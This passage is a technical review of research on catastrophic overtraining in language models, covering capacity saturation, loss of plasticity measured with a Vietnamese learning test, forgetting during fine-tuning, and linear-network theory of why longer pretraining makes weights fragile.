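The 90% range extends about threefold in each direction. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Training a model to decline uncertain questions lowers its score, and so its estimated size. The estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are 0.9, 1.3, 0.5 and 0.2 trillion parameters, which Li attributes to more refusals rather than smaller models. Strictly, the method estimates how many parameters an open model would need to recall as much as the tested model.

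Li also looked for a trend over time, which bears on saturation. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores for models of the same size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Developers were training small models on increasing amounts of text during this period, and if the extra text had stored more obscure facts in each parameter, scores should have risen. Small models did improve quickly on reasoning tests over the same period.

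We would expect that of full models, but also of models with spare room whose extra training text rarely mentioned the obscure facts. Li's regression includes model size and release date but not the number of pretraining tokens. The main calibration also leaves out models that post-training had visibly damaged, which are the cases that matter for the alignment tax. The score is a share of 1,400 questions, so it doesn't measure how many bits a model stores in total.

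### The budget of a 1-billion-parameter model

A model with 1 billion parameters can hold 250 megabytes (2 billion bits) at 2 bits per parameter, or 450 megabytes at 3.6 bits. For comparison, the refitted Chinchilla formula implies that even an ideal predictor would need about 2.6 bits per token of text (the formula's constant E, converted from nats to bits). At that rate, 3 trillion tokens contain about 7.9 trillion bits. Morris and colleagues put 15 trillion tokens at about 7 terabytes, or 3.7 bits per token, which would make the total larger.

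| Data | Bits | Compared with 2.0 billion bits | Compared with 3.6 billion bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 trillion pretraining tokens | 7.9 trillion | 3,900 times | 2,200 times |
| 200,000 answers, memorized word for word | 150 million | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| 200,000 new facts | 4.3 million | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The first row suggests that the model is full, but it is weak evidence that being full makes a model fragile. At these rates, the text contains more information than the model can store after about one token per parameter, so Chinchilla, at 20 tokens per parameter, would be as full as OLMo-1B at 2,500. If exceeding capacity in this sense made models fragile, the decline should begin very early in pretraining, not around 2,100 tokens per parameter, as it did for OLMo-1B.

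The comparison is misleading because most of the bits in a text, such as those recording which of several equally good words the author chose, don't help a model predict other texts. Only the part that helps with prediction competes for space, and nobody knows how large that part is. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. If the true figure is near that, a 1-billion-parameter model could hold only a fraction of it, and would run out of room if it learned efficiently. But their junk experiments show that models learn rare facts inefficiently.

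The capacity figures also come from models that only memorized. A language model stores grammar, reasoning habits and common phrases too, and no one knows how to measure these in bits. Researchers can therefore estimate a released model's capacity, but not how much of that capacity is in use.

### How much information fine-tuning adds

The other two rows of the table estimate how much information instruction tuning might need to store. These figures rest on assumptions, because none of the studies above measured the information content of a real instruction-tuning dataset. Springer and colleagues drew 200,000 examples from TULU. If an average answer has 250 tokens and each token contains 3 bits, the answers contain 150 million bits. That is close to an upper limit, because a model that learns a general way of answering doesn't need to memorize the answers.

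If each example instead taught one new fact, the total would be much smaller. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) fine-tunes models on invented biographies with 21.7 bits per fact, and at that size 200,000 examples would contain 4.3 million bits. Even for invented facts, the size depends on what is counted. The tests cover only part of each biography, and counting only that part gives 11.9 bits per fact.

On either estimate, a full 1-billion-parameter model would need to lose less than a tenth of its contents during fine-tuning. For a much smaller model, the share could be far larger. The 20 million fine-tuning tokens that Li, Gai and colleagues used contain about 60 million bits at 3 bits per token. At 2 bits per parameter, that equals the entire capacity of a 30-million-parameter model but only 5% of the capacity of a 600-million-parameter model. This could be one reason small models forget more,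 however long they were pretrained.

Saturation could also do harm by making a model easier to damage. A model with spare capacity may store information redundantly, so that a small disturbance destroys little, while in a full model every part of a weight matters. This would explain why random noise also did more damage to the 30-million-parameter models after longer pretraining, which displacement of old facts by new ones can't account for. The effect of 4-bit rounding on the biography models fits this idea, since the rounded models never held more than 0.7 bits per parameter.

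### Experiments that fill a model and then fine-tune it

A direct test would measure, in bits, how full several models are, fine-tune them all in the same way, and count the bits each one loses. No one appears to have published such a test, though three studies come close.

Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned their biography models with small low-rank updates to answer questions about half of the people, then tested them on the other half. Most models answered almost as accurately as they had recited the original biographies. Only those exactly at the limit of their capacity did worse, with accuracy lower by a factor of 1.2. Saturation predicts this pattern, but the experiment wasn't designed to measure forgetting. A model at its limit knows many facts only partly, so it may complete a familiar sentence correctly but fail when asked for the same fact in a different form. Allen-Zhu and Li also report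 only the best result from several update sizes, so ordinary fine-tuning may cause a larger drop.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes an 8-layer model that learns invented biographies until it recalls them perfectly, then learns 500 new people. Each person has six attributes with 127 to 221 possible values, so the attributes of all 500 contain 21,000 to 23,000 bits. The model's attention layers alone have about 8.4 million parameters, which could store nearly 17 million bits at 2 bits per parameter.

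The model's perfect recall of the old facts shows that they fitted, but not that the model was full. Filling it would have taken facts about roughly 400,000 people. Each person would then have appeared only about ten times in the 4.1 million biographies used for pretraining, probably too few for perfect recall. So the model most likely had plenty of spare capacity when fine-tuning began.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, come closest to addressing the question about overtraining. They pretrained two models with 6 million parameters on English and Spanish text, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish. To discourage forgetting, they penalized each model for changing its predictions on text it had generated before fine-tuning. The model with little pretraining improved at Spanish without getting worse at English.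 The overtrained model could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and the strength of the penalty determined how much each changed.

In a plain fine-tuning experiment, a model might forget simply because nothing in the training rewards it for remembering. Here the penalty rewarded remembering, and the overtrained model still could not do well on both languages. Models of the same size trained from scratch to convergence on different mixtures of English and Spanish couldn't reach a low loss on both either, which points to a shortage of capacity.

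In further runs, Marek and colleagues pretrained 6-million-parameter models for different lengths of time, then fine-tuned them until they reached a fixed loss on Spanish. Longer pretraining led to more forgetting, and with a strong penalty the most heavily pretrained models did not reach the target within 100 passes through the data. They also compared models of different sizes at the same pretraining loss, and the larger ones forgot less. But a larger model needs less text to reach a given loss, so the larger models also had fewer tokens per parameter, and this comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of tokens per parameter.

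Marek and colleagues acknowledge that they used model size and pretraining loss as stand-ins for capacity and did not measure the information in the weights. A model that fails to reach the Spanish target may be full, or it may have become harder to train for some other reason. The overtrained model also started with a lower English loss, so it had more English performance to lose. Most of their models had at most 46 million parameters, and at 2 bits per parameter the 6-million-parameter models could hold only 1.5 megabytes. A model that small may fill up at a ratio of tokens to parameters at which a much larger one would still have spare capacity.

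## Testing whether a long-trained model can still learn

The overtrained model that Marek and colleagues fine-tuned on Spanish may have struggled because it had no room for more knowledge, or because long training had made it worse at learning anything new, however much room it had left. Researchers call the second problem loss of plasticity. They test for it by giving a network the same amount of further training at different stages and checking whether it improves less at later stages.

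Loss of plasticity is different from forgetting. A model fine-tuned on medical questions has forgotten something if its grammar gets worse, and it has lost plasticity if it hardly improves at medicine. If its grammar stays the same, it could lose plasticity without any alignment tax. In practice the two may be linked, because a developer may raise the learning rate to improve a model that learns slowly, and the larger weight changes then damage more of what the model already knew.

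### Loss of plasticity in image models

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) traces reports of plasticity loss back more than two decades. Most of the modern evidence comes from small networks and images. According to the paper, Lyle and colleagues (2023) found that larger networks resisted plasticity loss better, and Dohare and colleagues (2024) found that smaller networks lost plasticity earlier. To counter the problem in networks that train in several rounds, Ash and Adams (2020) proposed shrinking the weights and adding a little noise to them at the start of each round, according to *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026).

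Researchers usually demonstrate the effect by training a network on a long sequence of tasks. If the tasks are about equally hard, a network that keeps its plasticity should learn the thousandth as well as the first. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) built a sequence of thousands of tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Standard training methods did much worse on later tasks, and Ash and Adams's remedy was among the methods that substantially reduced this decline.

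Springer and colleagues list four explanations that other researchers have proposed:

- Dormant units. A unit is one of the values that a layer calculates from its input. If a unit's output is close to zero for almost every input, training barely adjusts the weights attached to it, and the network effectively becomes smaller.
- Weight growth. Weights tend to get larger during long training. A step of a given size then changes them by a smaller proportion, which can slow learning.
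- Falling feature rank. The values inside a layer come to vary in fewer independent ways, so later training has less variety to build on.
- Curvature. The loss becomes flat in more and more directions, so moving the weights in those directions achieves little.

Sharpness describes only the steepest direction, so it differs from curvature in this sense. A model could become steeper in one direction and flatter in many others. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues say that researchers have not agreed on which of the proposed causes matters most.

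### A Vietnamese test for eight models

Earlier studies of plasticity in language models had used artificial text, very small models or only a handful of tasks. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, who work at the AI company Zyphra, wanted natural text and a sequence that could continue indefinitely. They trained eight models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting embeddings. The procedure was:

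1. Train the model on 5 billion tokens of English, then on the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian. These eight blocks make up one cycle of 40 billion tokens.
2. Copy the model and train the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measuring its loss on separate Vietnamese text every 95 steps.
3. Calculate the area under the curve of these losses. A smaller area means that the loss fell earlier, so the model learned faster.
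4. Discard the copy and continue the original model with the next cycle.

They chose Vietnamese because it belongs to a different language family from the other eight, so knowledge of those languages should help relatively little. They reported each result as a percentage change from the area after the first cycle. For example, an increase from 2.70 after the first cycle to 2.73 after the tenth would be +1.1%, meaning that the model had become slightly worse at learning Vietnamese.

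Every model eventually got worse. The two smallest declined right after the first cycle, while the 83M model kept improving until the seventh. The larger models also improved more before declining, because training on other languages helped them with Vietnamese. The 53M model improved by 0.5% and the 314M model by just over 1.5%.

These changes are small. In a separate comparison, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained three of the models on a single language and then on Vietnamese. The area was 1.7% to 2.0% larger after the least helpful language than after English. The choice of first language therefore affected the area at least as much as many cycles of training improved it for the 314M model.

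The Vietnamese test also uses far more text than normal post-training. Its 5 billion tokens are 250 times the amount that Li, Gai and colleagues used for fine-tuning. For the smallest model, that is about 1,000 tokens per parameter. The test is closer to continued pretraining in a new language than to instruction tuning.

### When the decline begins

To find more precisely when the decline begins, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues ran extra tests within the relevant cycles. They tested only after Chinese, German and Russian, which help with Vietnamese to a similar degree. They then averaged every three neighbouring results and took the lowest point of the smoothed curve as the onset. The first three columns of the table are theirs, and the others are calculated by division.

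| Model | Onset (blocks) | Tokens at onset | Tokens per parameter, without embeddings | Tokens per parameter, with embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5M | 6 | 30B | 6,080 | 550 |
| 12M | 6 | 30B | 2,490 | 370 |
| 27M | 16 | 80B | 2,870 | 690 |
| 39M | 18 | 90B | 2,280 | 650 |
| 53M | 54 | 270B | 5,040 | 1,670 |
| 83M | 54 | 270B | 3,250 | 1,280 |
| 106M | 62 | 310B | 2,920 | 1,270 |
| 314M | 118 | 590B | 1,870 | 1,150 |

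They then fitted a formula to the onsets:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.827

T is the number of blocks before the decline and P is the number of parameters without embeddings. Each block has 5 billion tokens, so multiplying by 5 billion and dividing by P gives the threshold in tokens per parameter:

D/P = 65,000 / P^0.173

For the 5M model, this gives about 4,500 tokens per parameter. For a model with 1 billion parameters, it gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens (1,800 per parameter), and for one with 7 billion, about 9 trillion tokens (1,300 per parameter). The estimates for 1 billion and 7 billion parameters are extrapolations, because the largest model in the experiment had 314 million.

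By this formula, the ratio of tokens to parameters at the threshold falls slowly as models get larger. Doubling the parameters raises the number of tokens at the onset by 77% and lowers the ratio by about 11%. The critical data size for quantization depends much less on model size. By Kumar and colleagues' formula, doubling the parameters raises it by only 27%.

Even the slow fall is uncertain. The fitted exponent of 0.827 has a standard error of 0.103, and with only eight models its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 1.08. That interval includes 1, which would mean a fixed ratio at every size. The individual measurements are also rough, since the 12M model began to decline at the same point as the 5M model, and the 53M model at the same point as the 83M model.

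How parameters are counted matters even more. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues left out the embeddings because their size depends mainly on the vocabulary of 151,680 tokens. But embeddings make up 91% of the parameters in the smallest model and 38% in the largest. With embeddings included, the ratio at the onset tends to rise with model size, from about 550 to 1,150 tokens per parameter. If embeddings store useful information, as they did in Basareh and colleagues' models, leaving them out understates the small models' capacity.

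Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that their formula agrees with Springer and colleagues' results. OLMo-1B got worse after more than 2 trillion tokens, close to the predicted 1.8 trillion, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no consistent decline at budgets far below the predicted 9 trillion. The agreement is weaker than it looks because many other results would also have fit. The 95% confidence interval for the fitted line runs from roughly 0.8 to 4.2 trillion tokens at 1 billion parameters and from 2.4 to 34 trillion at 7 billion. Springer and colleagues also tested models after a short fine-tuning run, while Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured how quickly models learned a new language.

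A model learns Vietnamese best at the onset, so a model just past it has lost very little of that ability. The 27M model passed its best point at 80 billion tokens but did not fall back to its starting level until 320 billion, or about 11,500 tokens per non-embedding parameter.

### The decline without changes of language or learning rate

Switching a model suddenly from Portuguese to Russian causes a disruption that doesn't occur in ordinary pretraining. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues therefore trained the 5M, 12M and 27M models on a steady mixture of all eight languages and ran the Vietnamese test after every 5 billion tokens. All three still lost plasticity eventually, and the larger models again did so later. The 27M model returned to its starting level after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages came in blocks. The comparison is only approximate, because the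 first test came after 5 billion tokens with the mixture and after 40 billion with the blocks.

Both experiments kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, so the decline can't come from lowering it late in pretraining, the main rival explanation for the results on OLMo-1B. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also reset the optimiser, which stores a running average of recent updates, at the start of each block. This makes it more likely that the decline comes from the weights themselves.

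By contrast, 4-bit rounding did roughly the same amount of damage to SmolLM3 across trillions of tokens of training while the learning rate was constant. The two results are compatible if fragility and loss of plasticity have different causes, since rounding measures how easily a model loses old abilities and the Vietnamese test measures how quickly it gains new ones.

Lack of space explains this result less naturally than it explains Marek and colleagues' result, because their experiment included a penalty that discouraged forgetting. The Vietnamese test does not reward a model for remembering Russian or Japanese, so a full model could overwrite them. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did not report how much of the other languages the copies lost, so their results don't show whether the copies forgot them.

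One weakness of the test is how it sets the learning rate. The rates were chosen by training new models on 5 billion tokens of English, and the paper describes no further tuning as the models aged. A developer would tune the rate for the model being trained. If older models learn best at lower rates, some of the measured decline may come from a rate that is too high for them.

### Looking for the cause inside the models

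Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues checked whether two of the proposed causes, weight growth and dormant units, appeared when the models began to decline. They also examined the attention heads, the parts of a layer that set how much each earlier token counts when the model processes the current one.

Average weight size mostly grew during training, but its changes did not match the decline in the models' ability to learn. In the 53M model, it rose throughout the first seven cycles, while the model was still getting better at learning Vietnamese. In the 106M model, it fell steadily from the eighth cycle, when the decline started, to the twentieth.

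A unit counted as dormant if its average output was at most 1% of its layer's average. Dormant units accumulated in the two larger models, mostly in a single layer of each. More than 95% of the units in the eighth layer of the 53M model became dormant, as did nearly 80% of those in the tenth layer of the 106M model. But the 12M model lost the most plasticity of the three, and its share of dormant units did not increase after the fifth cycle.

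An attention head can become less useful by spreading its attention almost evenly over the text (a lazy head) or by concentrating it on very few tokens (a collapsed head). The share of collapsed heads rose in the 53M model and fell in the 106M model. Lazy heads became more common before the decline in the 106M model, but only after it in the 12M model.

None of these measurements reliably predicts the decline. Together they suggest that parts of a network stop contributing during long training, but they don't show that this slows learning, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues observed the changes without intervening. The researchers did not test the explanations based on feature rank or curvature.

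Kim and colleagues found that in OLMo-1B, the narrowing of the model's internal memory correlated strongly (0.94) with how much it learned from new text. They then tried something similar to reviving dormant units, scaling up the weights that control the least active half of the final checkpoint's feed-forward memory. This helped, but the model still did worse than a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining that used its memory about as broadly, so inactivity probably explains only part of the problem.

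### New facts in released models

If plasticity declines with tokens per parameter, released models with higher ratios should learn less from new text. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) continued pretraining six models on web pages collected after each model's knowledge cutoff. The models then answered questions drawn from daily news about events before and after the cutoff. The last two columns show the change in accuracy on questions about events after the cutoff.

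| Model | Tokens per parameter (approximate) | True/false | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 600 | +12.2 points | +5.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,875 | +1.9 | +3.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2,000 | +5.1 | +4.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,000 | +4.9 | +6.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4,200 | +4.8 | +3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7,300 | −1.1 | +1.2 |

The model with the lowest ratio gained the most, and the one with the highest gained the least. Using a different score that weights every possible answer equally, Öncel and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.63 between the ratio and the gain, with Llama 3.1 8B as the clear exception. With six models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in five. Öncel and colleagues also acknowledge that the models differ in their data and design.

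Some of the gain may not be new knowledge. OLMo 2 7B improved by 16.7 points on true/false questions about events before its cutoff, more than it gained on later events. Before the extra training, it answered only 54% of the later true/false questions correctly, so it may partly have learned to handle such questions better. Crawlers had also visited many of the new web pages before.

This overlap with earlier text may explain why the extra training did little general harm. Every model's average over 13 general tests stayed within 0.01 of its starting point, even at 7,300 tokens per parameter. But across 191 combinations of model and training settings, the models lost about 0.6 previously correct answers for each extra answer gained. They forgot more under the settings that taught them more.

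### Are overtrained models less plastic or more?

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues describe Springer and colleagues' work as a study of plasticity loss under another name. On this reading, an overtrained model is hard to fine-tune because it has become worse at learning. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion argue almost the opposite, that overtrained models are more plastic and less stable, meaning they learn new features more readily and lose old ones more easily.

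Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues base their view on how fast the loss falls on unseen text in a new language. Rofin and colleagues instead fine-tuned released models of about 1 to 3 billion parameters on instructions, and tracked the loss on the fine-tuning examples, the scores on general tests, and how far the models' internal representations had moved. They deliberately did not measure performance on new instruction-following examples, so their results show that later checkpoints change more and forget more, but not that they become better assistants.

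Part of the disagreement is about what "plastic" means. Han and colleagues, who study stronger weight decay in pretraining as a remedy, define a plastic model as one that performs well on a task after fine-tuning on it. By that definition, a model whose internal features change a lot without much improvement on the task is not very plastic. Rofin and colleagues would call the same model plastic because its features changed. They also found that training steps on later checkpoints are more likely to overshoot the point where the loss is lowest, so a model can change a lot and still learn slowly.

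Kim and colleagues measured learning and forgetting in the same models at several learning rates. They trained OLMo-1B checkpoints on about 210 million tokens of medical abstracts, with 130 paragraphs of invented facts mixed in. They defined learning as the percentage improvement in the log-probability that the model gave to the correct words about those facts, and forgetting as the percentage fall in the average score on six general tests.

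| Checkpoint (pretraining steps) | 118,000 | 369,000 | 554,000 | 738,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning, at a rate of 0.001 | 17.3 | 15.7 | 10.7 | 5.0 |
| Learning, at 0.0004 | 25.2 | 24.8 | 21.4 | 18.8 |
| Learning, at 0.0001 | 21.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 22.6 |
| Forgetting, at 0.001 | 16.7 | 20.3 | 23.0 | 23.5 |
| Forgetting, at 0.0004 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 17.0 | 19.5 |
| Forgetting, at 0.0001 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 7.3 |

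At the highest learning rate, the last checkpoint learned less than a third as much as the first. At the lowest rate, it learned slightly more than the first but forgot three times as much. Longer pretraining therefore made OLMo-1B more fragile even when it did not reduce how much the model learned. The higher rates exceed any that Springer and colleagues tried for instruction tuning, so the sharp falls in learning probably have little bearing on ordinary post-training.

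This fits Springer and colleagues' results better than a general loss of plasticity does, because their longer-pretrained models often forgot more while still improving at the new task. The clearest exception is TREC, a question-classification task.

Kim and colleagues' checkpoints do not show how much of the greater fragility comes from the extra text, because OLMo-1B's learning rate fell as its token count rose. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the learning rate constant, but they measured only learning, not fragility.

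## Mathematical models of why more pretraining makes weights fragile

In the noise and fine-tuning experiments, the same change to a model's weights did more damage after longer pretraining. To find out why, Springer and colleagues studied a network that only multiplies its input by two matrices. It is far simpler than a language model, but its behaviour can be solved exactly and checked by hand.

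### A network that learns one feature at a time

A matrix turns one list of numbers into another. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it sends to perpendicular output directions, stretching or shrinking each by a fixed factor called a singular value. A matrix with singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 quadruples the length of an input along its strongest direction and halves the length of an input along its weakest. Springer and colleagues call the singular values features and use them to stand for patterns in the pretraining data, with larger values for more prominent patterns.

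The pretraining task is to reproduce a d × d target matrix. The network is the product of two d × d matrices, W₁W₂, and its loss is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of this product and those of the target. Training starts with weights close to zero.

The network stores part of each feature in W₁ and part in W₂, and the update to one part is proportional to the size of the other. A feature that is almost absent therefore grows slowly at first and then speeds up. Its growth rate is also proportional to its singular value, so the feature with the largest singular value appears first, and one with half that value takes about twice as long. Saxe et al. and Gidel et al. showed earlier that if the starting weights are small enough, the network learns each feature almost completely before the next one emerges.

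The loss is the sum of the squared values of the features not yet learned. With the four values above, it starts at 21.25 and falls to 5.25, 1.25, 0.25 and 0. More pretraining keeps lowering the unmodified network's loss, but by less with each feature learned.

### What random noise does

Springer and colleagues then add random noise with variance γ² to every weight in both matrices, much as they did in their experiment on the 30-million-parameter models. A feature of size σ has a strength of √σ in each matrix, so noise in one matrix is multiplied by the √σ in the other and causes a squared error proportional to σ. Summed over d rows or columns and over both matrices, this adds 2dγ²σ to the expected loss for each learned feature. The noise also adds d³γ⁴, which doesn't depend on training.

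Learning feature n removes the loss σₙ² that came from not knowing it. The loss of the noisy network therefore changes by

2dγ²σₙ − σₙ² = (2dγ² − σₙ) · σₙ

Learning the feature helps if σₙ is above 2dγ² and hurts if it is below. With d = 4 and γ² = 0.1, the threshold is 0.8. Halving γ² lowers it to 0.4.

| Feature learned | Size σ | Change in loss, γ² = 0.1 | Loss after noise, γ² = 0.1 | Change in loss, γ² = 0.05 | Loss after noise, γ² = 0.05 |
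|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4 | −12.8 | 9.09 | −14.4 | 7.01 |
| 2nd | 2 | −2.4 | 6.69 | −3.2 | 3.81 |
| 3rd | 1 | −0.2 | 6.49 | −0.6 | 3.21 |
| 4th | 0.5 | +0.15 | 6.64 | −0.05 | 3.16 |

With the larger noise, the first three features help and the fourth hurts, so the inflection point comes after the third. With the smaller noise, all four help. In both cases each feature adds less damage than the one before (3.2, 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4 at the higher noise level). Longer pretraining eventually does net harm because the gain is proportional to σ² and the damage only to σ, so the gain shrinks faster as the features get smaller.

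Springer and colleagues describe catastrophic overtraining under noise as inevitable, but their theorem applies only if the noise is large enough compared with the smallest feature. The formal version requires γ² to exceed the smallest feature divided by d, which is 0.125 in this example and twice what the formula requires. The proof needs this margin because features the network has not yet learned are tiny rather than exactly zero. "Inevitable" would better describe a task with a long tail of ever smaller features, where even slight noise would eventually be too much for one of them. Language may well be such a task, since most facts are rare.

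The network doesn't explain why larger models lose less when quantized. Its threshold rises with d, so noise of the same size per weight does more harm in a wider network. Developers usually give wider layers smaller initial weights. Noise scaled to those weights would roughly cancel this effect but would not make the wider network more robust.

### What fine-tuning does

For fine-tuning, Springer and colleagues define a new target matrix with the same input and output directions as the old one but different singular values. Call a feature's size σ_pre in the pretraining task and σ_ft in the new one. Two properties of the network make the result easy to derive:

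- A feature that is zero in both matrices stays at zero, because the update to each part is proportional to the other part.
- Each learned feature moves from σ_pre to σ_ft independently of the others.

After fine-tuning, each learned feature therefore adds (σ_ft − σ_pre)² to the loss on the pretraining task. Had the network never learned it, the feature would have added σ_pre². Learning one more feature before fine-tuning changes the final pretraining loss by

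(σ_ft − σ_pre)² − σ_pre² = σ_ft · (σ_ft − 2σ_pre)

The damage outweighs the gain when σ_ft is more than twice σ_pre. The damage alone, (σ_ft − σ_pre)², is positive whenever the two tasks differ on that feature, so it adds up as pretraining continues, which is how progressive sensitivity arises in this network.

In the formula, if the new task does not use a feature at all, σ_ft is zero and so is the change. Fine-tuning erases the feature and leaves the network where it would have been without learning it. Forgetting alone can therefore waste pretraining but can't make it harmful. Pretraining becomes harmful only if fine-tuning enlarges a feature so much that the network overuses it on the old task.

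Springer and colleagues call two tasks (α, r)-misaligned if σ_ft is more than α times σ_pre for every feature after the r-th. They prove that if α is large enough, the pretraining loss after fine-tuning rises with every feature learned after the r-th. The formula gives a threshold of α = 2, but the formal proof uses 4 to leave room for approximation errors.

They also study a penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights, with strength λ. Each learned feature then ends at a weighted average of its old and new values, (σ_ft + λσ_pre)/(1 + λ). This divides the damage by (1 + λ)², so more pretraining hurts only when σ_ft exceeds (2 + λ) times σ_pre. The table gives the loss on each task when the old features are again 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 and the new task requires 5, 3, 2.5 and 2.

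| Features learned in pretraining | Old task, before fine-tuning | Old task, after (λ = 0) | Old task, after (λ = 1) | New task, after (λ = 0) | New task, after (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 | 6.25 | 5.50 | 19.25 | 19.50 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 1.75 | 10.25 | 10.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 4.50 | 1.31 | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| 4 | 0 | 6.50 | 1.63 | 0 | 1.63 |

Without the penalty, the old task is best preserved after two features. With λ = 1, it is best preserved after three, but performance on the new task is worse in every row. Springer and colleagues prove that, in general, a stronger penalty delays the inflection point and worsens performance on the new task. A lower fine-tuning learning rate had a similar effect in their experiments.

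### How far the assumptions carry over

The new-task columns show that this network's loss on the new task falls with every extra feature it learns in pretraining, so overtraining can only hurt the old task. This doesn't match the experiments, where OLMo-1B also got worse at following instructions and the 30-million-parameter models got worse at RTE and TREC.

The theorem also depends heavily on the assumption that zero features stay at zero. Real networks can learn new features in fine-tuning. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes two fine-tuning methods that taught a new feature to a network of 100 ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, while barely distorting the old features. Even in the linear network, the unlearned features are not exactly zero, and the proof requires fine-tuning to end before they can grow.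 If fine-tuning without the penalty went on long enough, every network would end up with the new task's values however long its pretraining had been, and the inflection point would disappear. The assumption may still be reasonable, because post-training is usually short compared with pretraining.

Because the two tasks share their directions, the features don't interfere with one another. A real dataset would probably mix old directions with new ones. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) divides the new task into shared and new features. But it assumes that pretraining has recovered its target perfectly, so it doesn't show how fragility changes during pretraining.

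The linear network also has room for all d features, and learning one never displaces another. Fragility can therefore increase without saturation, although saturation may still play a part in language models. Springer and colleagues train the network on the exact average loss, as if data were unlimited, so it can't be used to test whether tokens per parameter matter. "More pretraining" here means more training time, and once the network has learned every feature, its fragility stops rising.

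The order of training does not affect where fine-tuning ends in this network. If developers mixed in pretraining data and then phased it out, each learned feature would still finish at σ_ft. But Patil and colleagues found that the same method reduced the damage in OLMo-1B.

### Does alignment data meet the condition?

Overtraining does net harm in this network only if the new task relies more than twice as heavily on the features that pretraining learned last. Springer and colleagues did not check whether any of their fine-tuning datasets meets this condition, and it isn't obvious how to measure singular values for a language model.

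Some properties of alignment data seem to fit. Text in which an assistant politely answers or declines a request is rare on the web but makes up nearly all of an instruction dataset. A model that strengthened these patterns too much might treat an ordinary web page as a request for help, which would raise its loss on web text without removing any knowledge. An instruction dataset mentions few obscure facts, however, so their σ_ft should be close to zero, and the network predicts no net harm from having learned them.

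The small-model experiments give mixed support. Code and mathematics are probably much rarer on the web than everyday social situations, which would explain why they harmed long-trained models and social situations did not. But film reviews are common on the web, and they did harm too. Each run also used a different learning rate, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Features built on other features

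Features in the linear network are independent, so learning a new one doesn't make the old ones more important. Kumar and colleagues suggest that language models may learn hierarchically, with later features depending on earlier ones. They present this as speculation in an appendix and don't test it.

Their main example comes from work by Abbe and colleagues on "staircase" functions. Consider x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each x is +1 or −1. A network learns x₁ first, uses it to build x₁x₂, and uses that to build x₁x₂x₃. Learning x₁x₂x₃ directly would take much longer. Suppose a disturbance weakens the network's version of x₁ by 10%. If the network has learned only x₁, the mean squared error is 0.01. If it has also learned x₁x₂, that term shrinks by 10% too and the error is 0.02. With all three terms, the error is 0.03. The same disturbance causes a larger error because more of what the network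 has learned depends on x₁.

Kumar and colleagues also cite research on sparse parity, a task in which the answer depends on whether a few hidden inputs contain an odd or even number of ones. Networks learn it by amplifying a very faint initial signal, which requires precise gradients.

If later features depend on earlier ones, as the hierarchical explanation holds, disturbing only the early features should do more damage as pretraining continues. In the linear network, disturbing an early feature would do the same damage throughout pretraining, and total damage would grow only because there are more features to disturb. Researchers could test these predictions at several checkpoints by disturbing only the parts of a model that support early-learned skills, though those parts would be hard to find in a language model.

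In the same appendix, Kumar and colleagues suggest that the loss gets steeper around the weights during training. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* develops that explanation and attributes the steepness to the falling learning rate.

### When pretraining leaves too little signal to learn from

Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier (2026), in *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning*, offer a theory in which more pretraining can worsen performance on the new task itself. They criticise Springer and colleagues' analysis for covering only linear networks and for relying on a penalty that keeps the weights near their pretrained values. The first criticism is fair, but the second is not, because Springer and colleagues' main overtraining theorem sets the penalty to zero.

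In this model, the correct answer depends on a single direction in the input. Pretraining has found that direction, but only at a strength μ between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfect. Fine-tuning freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction, similar to a low-rank update, with its own strength u and direction. The correction starts with almost no strength and a random direction, so its overlap m with the correct direction is also close to zero.

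In the linear case the loss is

(1 − μ)² − 2(1 − μ)·u·m + u²

Only the middle term favors a correction in the right direction, and it shrinks as μ approaches 1. Better pretraining therefore leaves a weaker signal, and the correction takes longer to align with the right direction. By their formula, this takes about 21 times as long at μ = 0.9 as at μ = 0.5.

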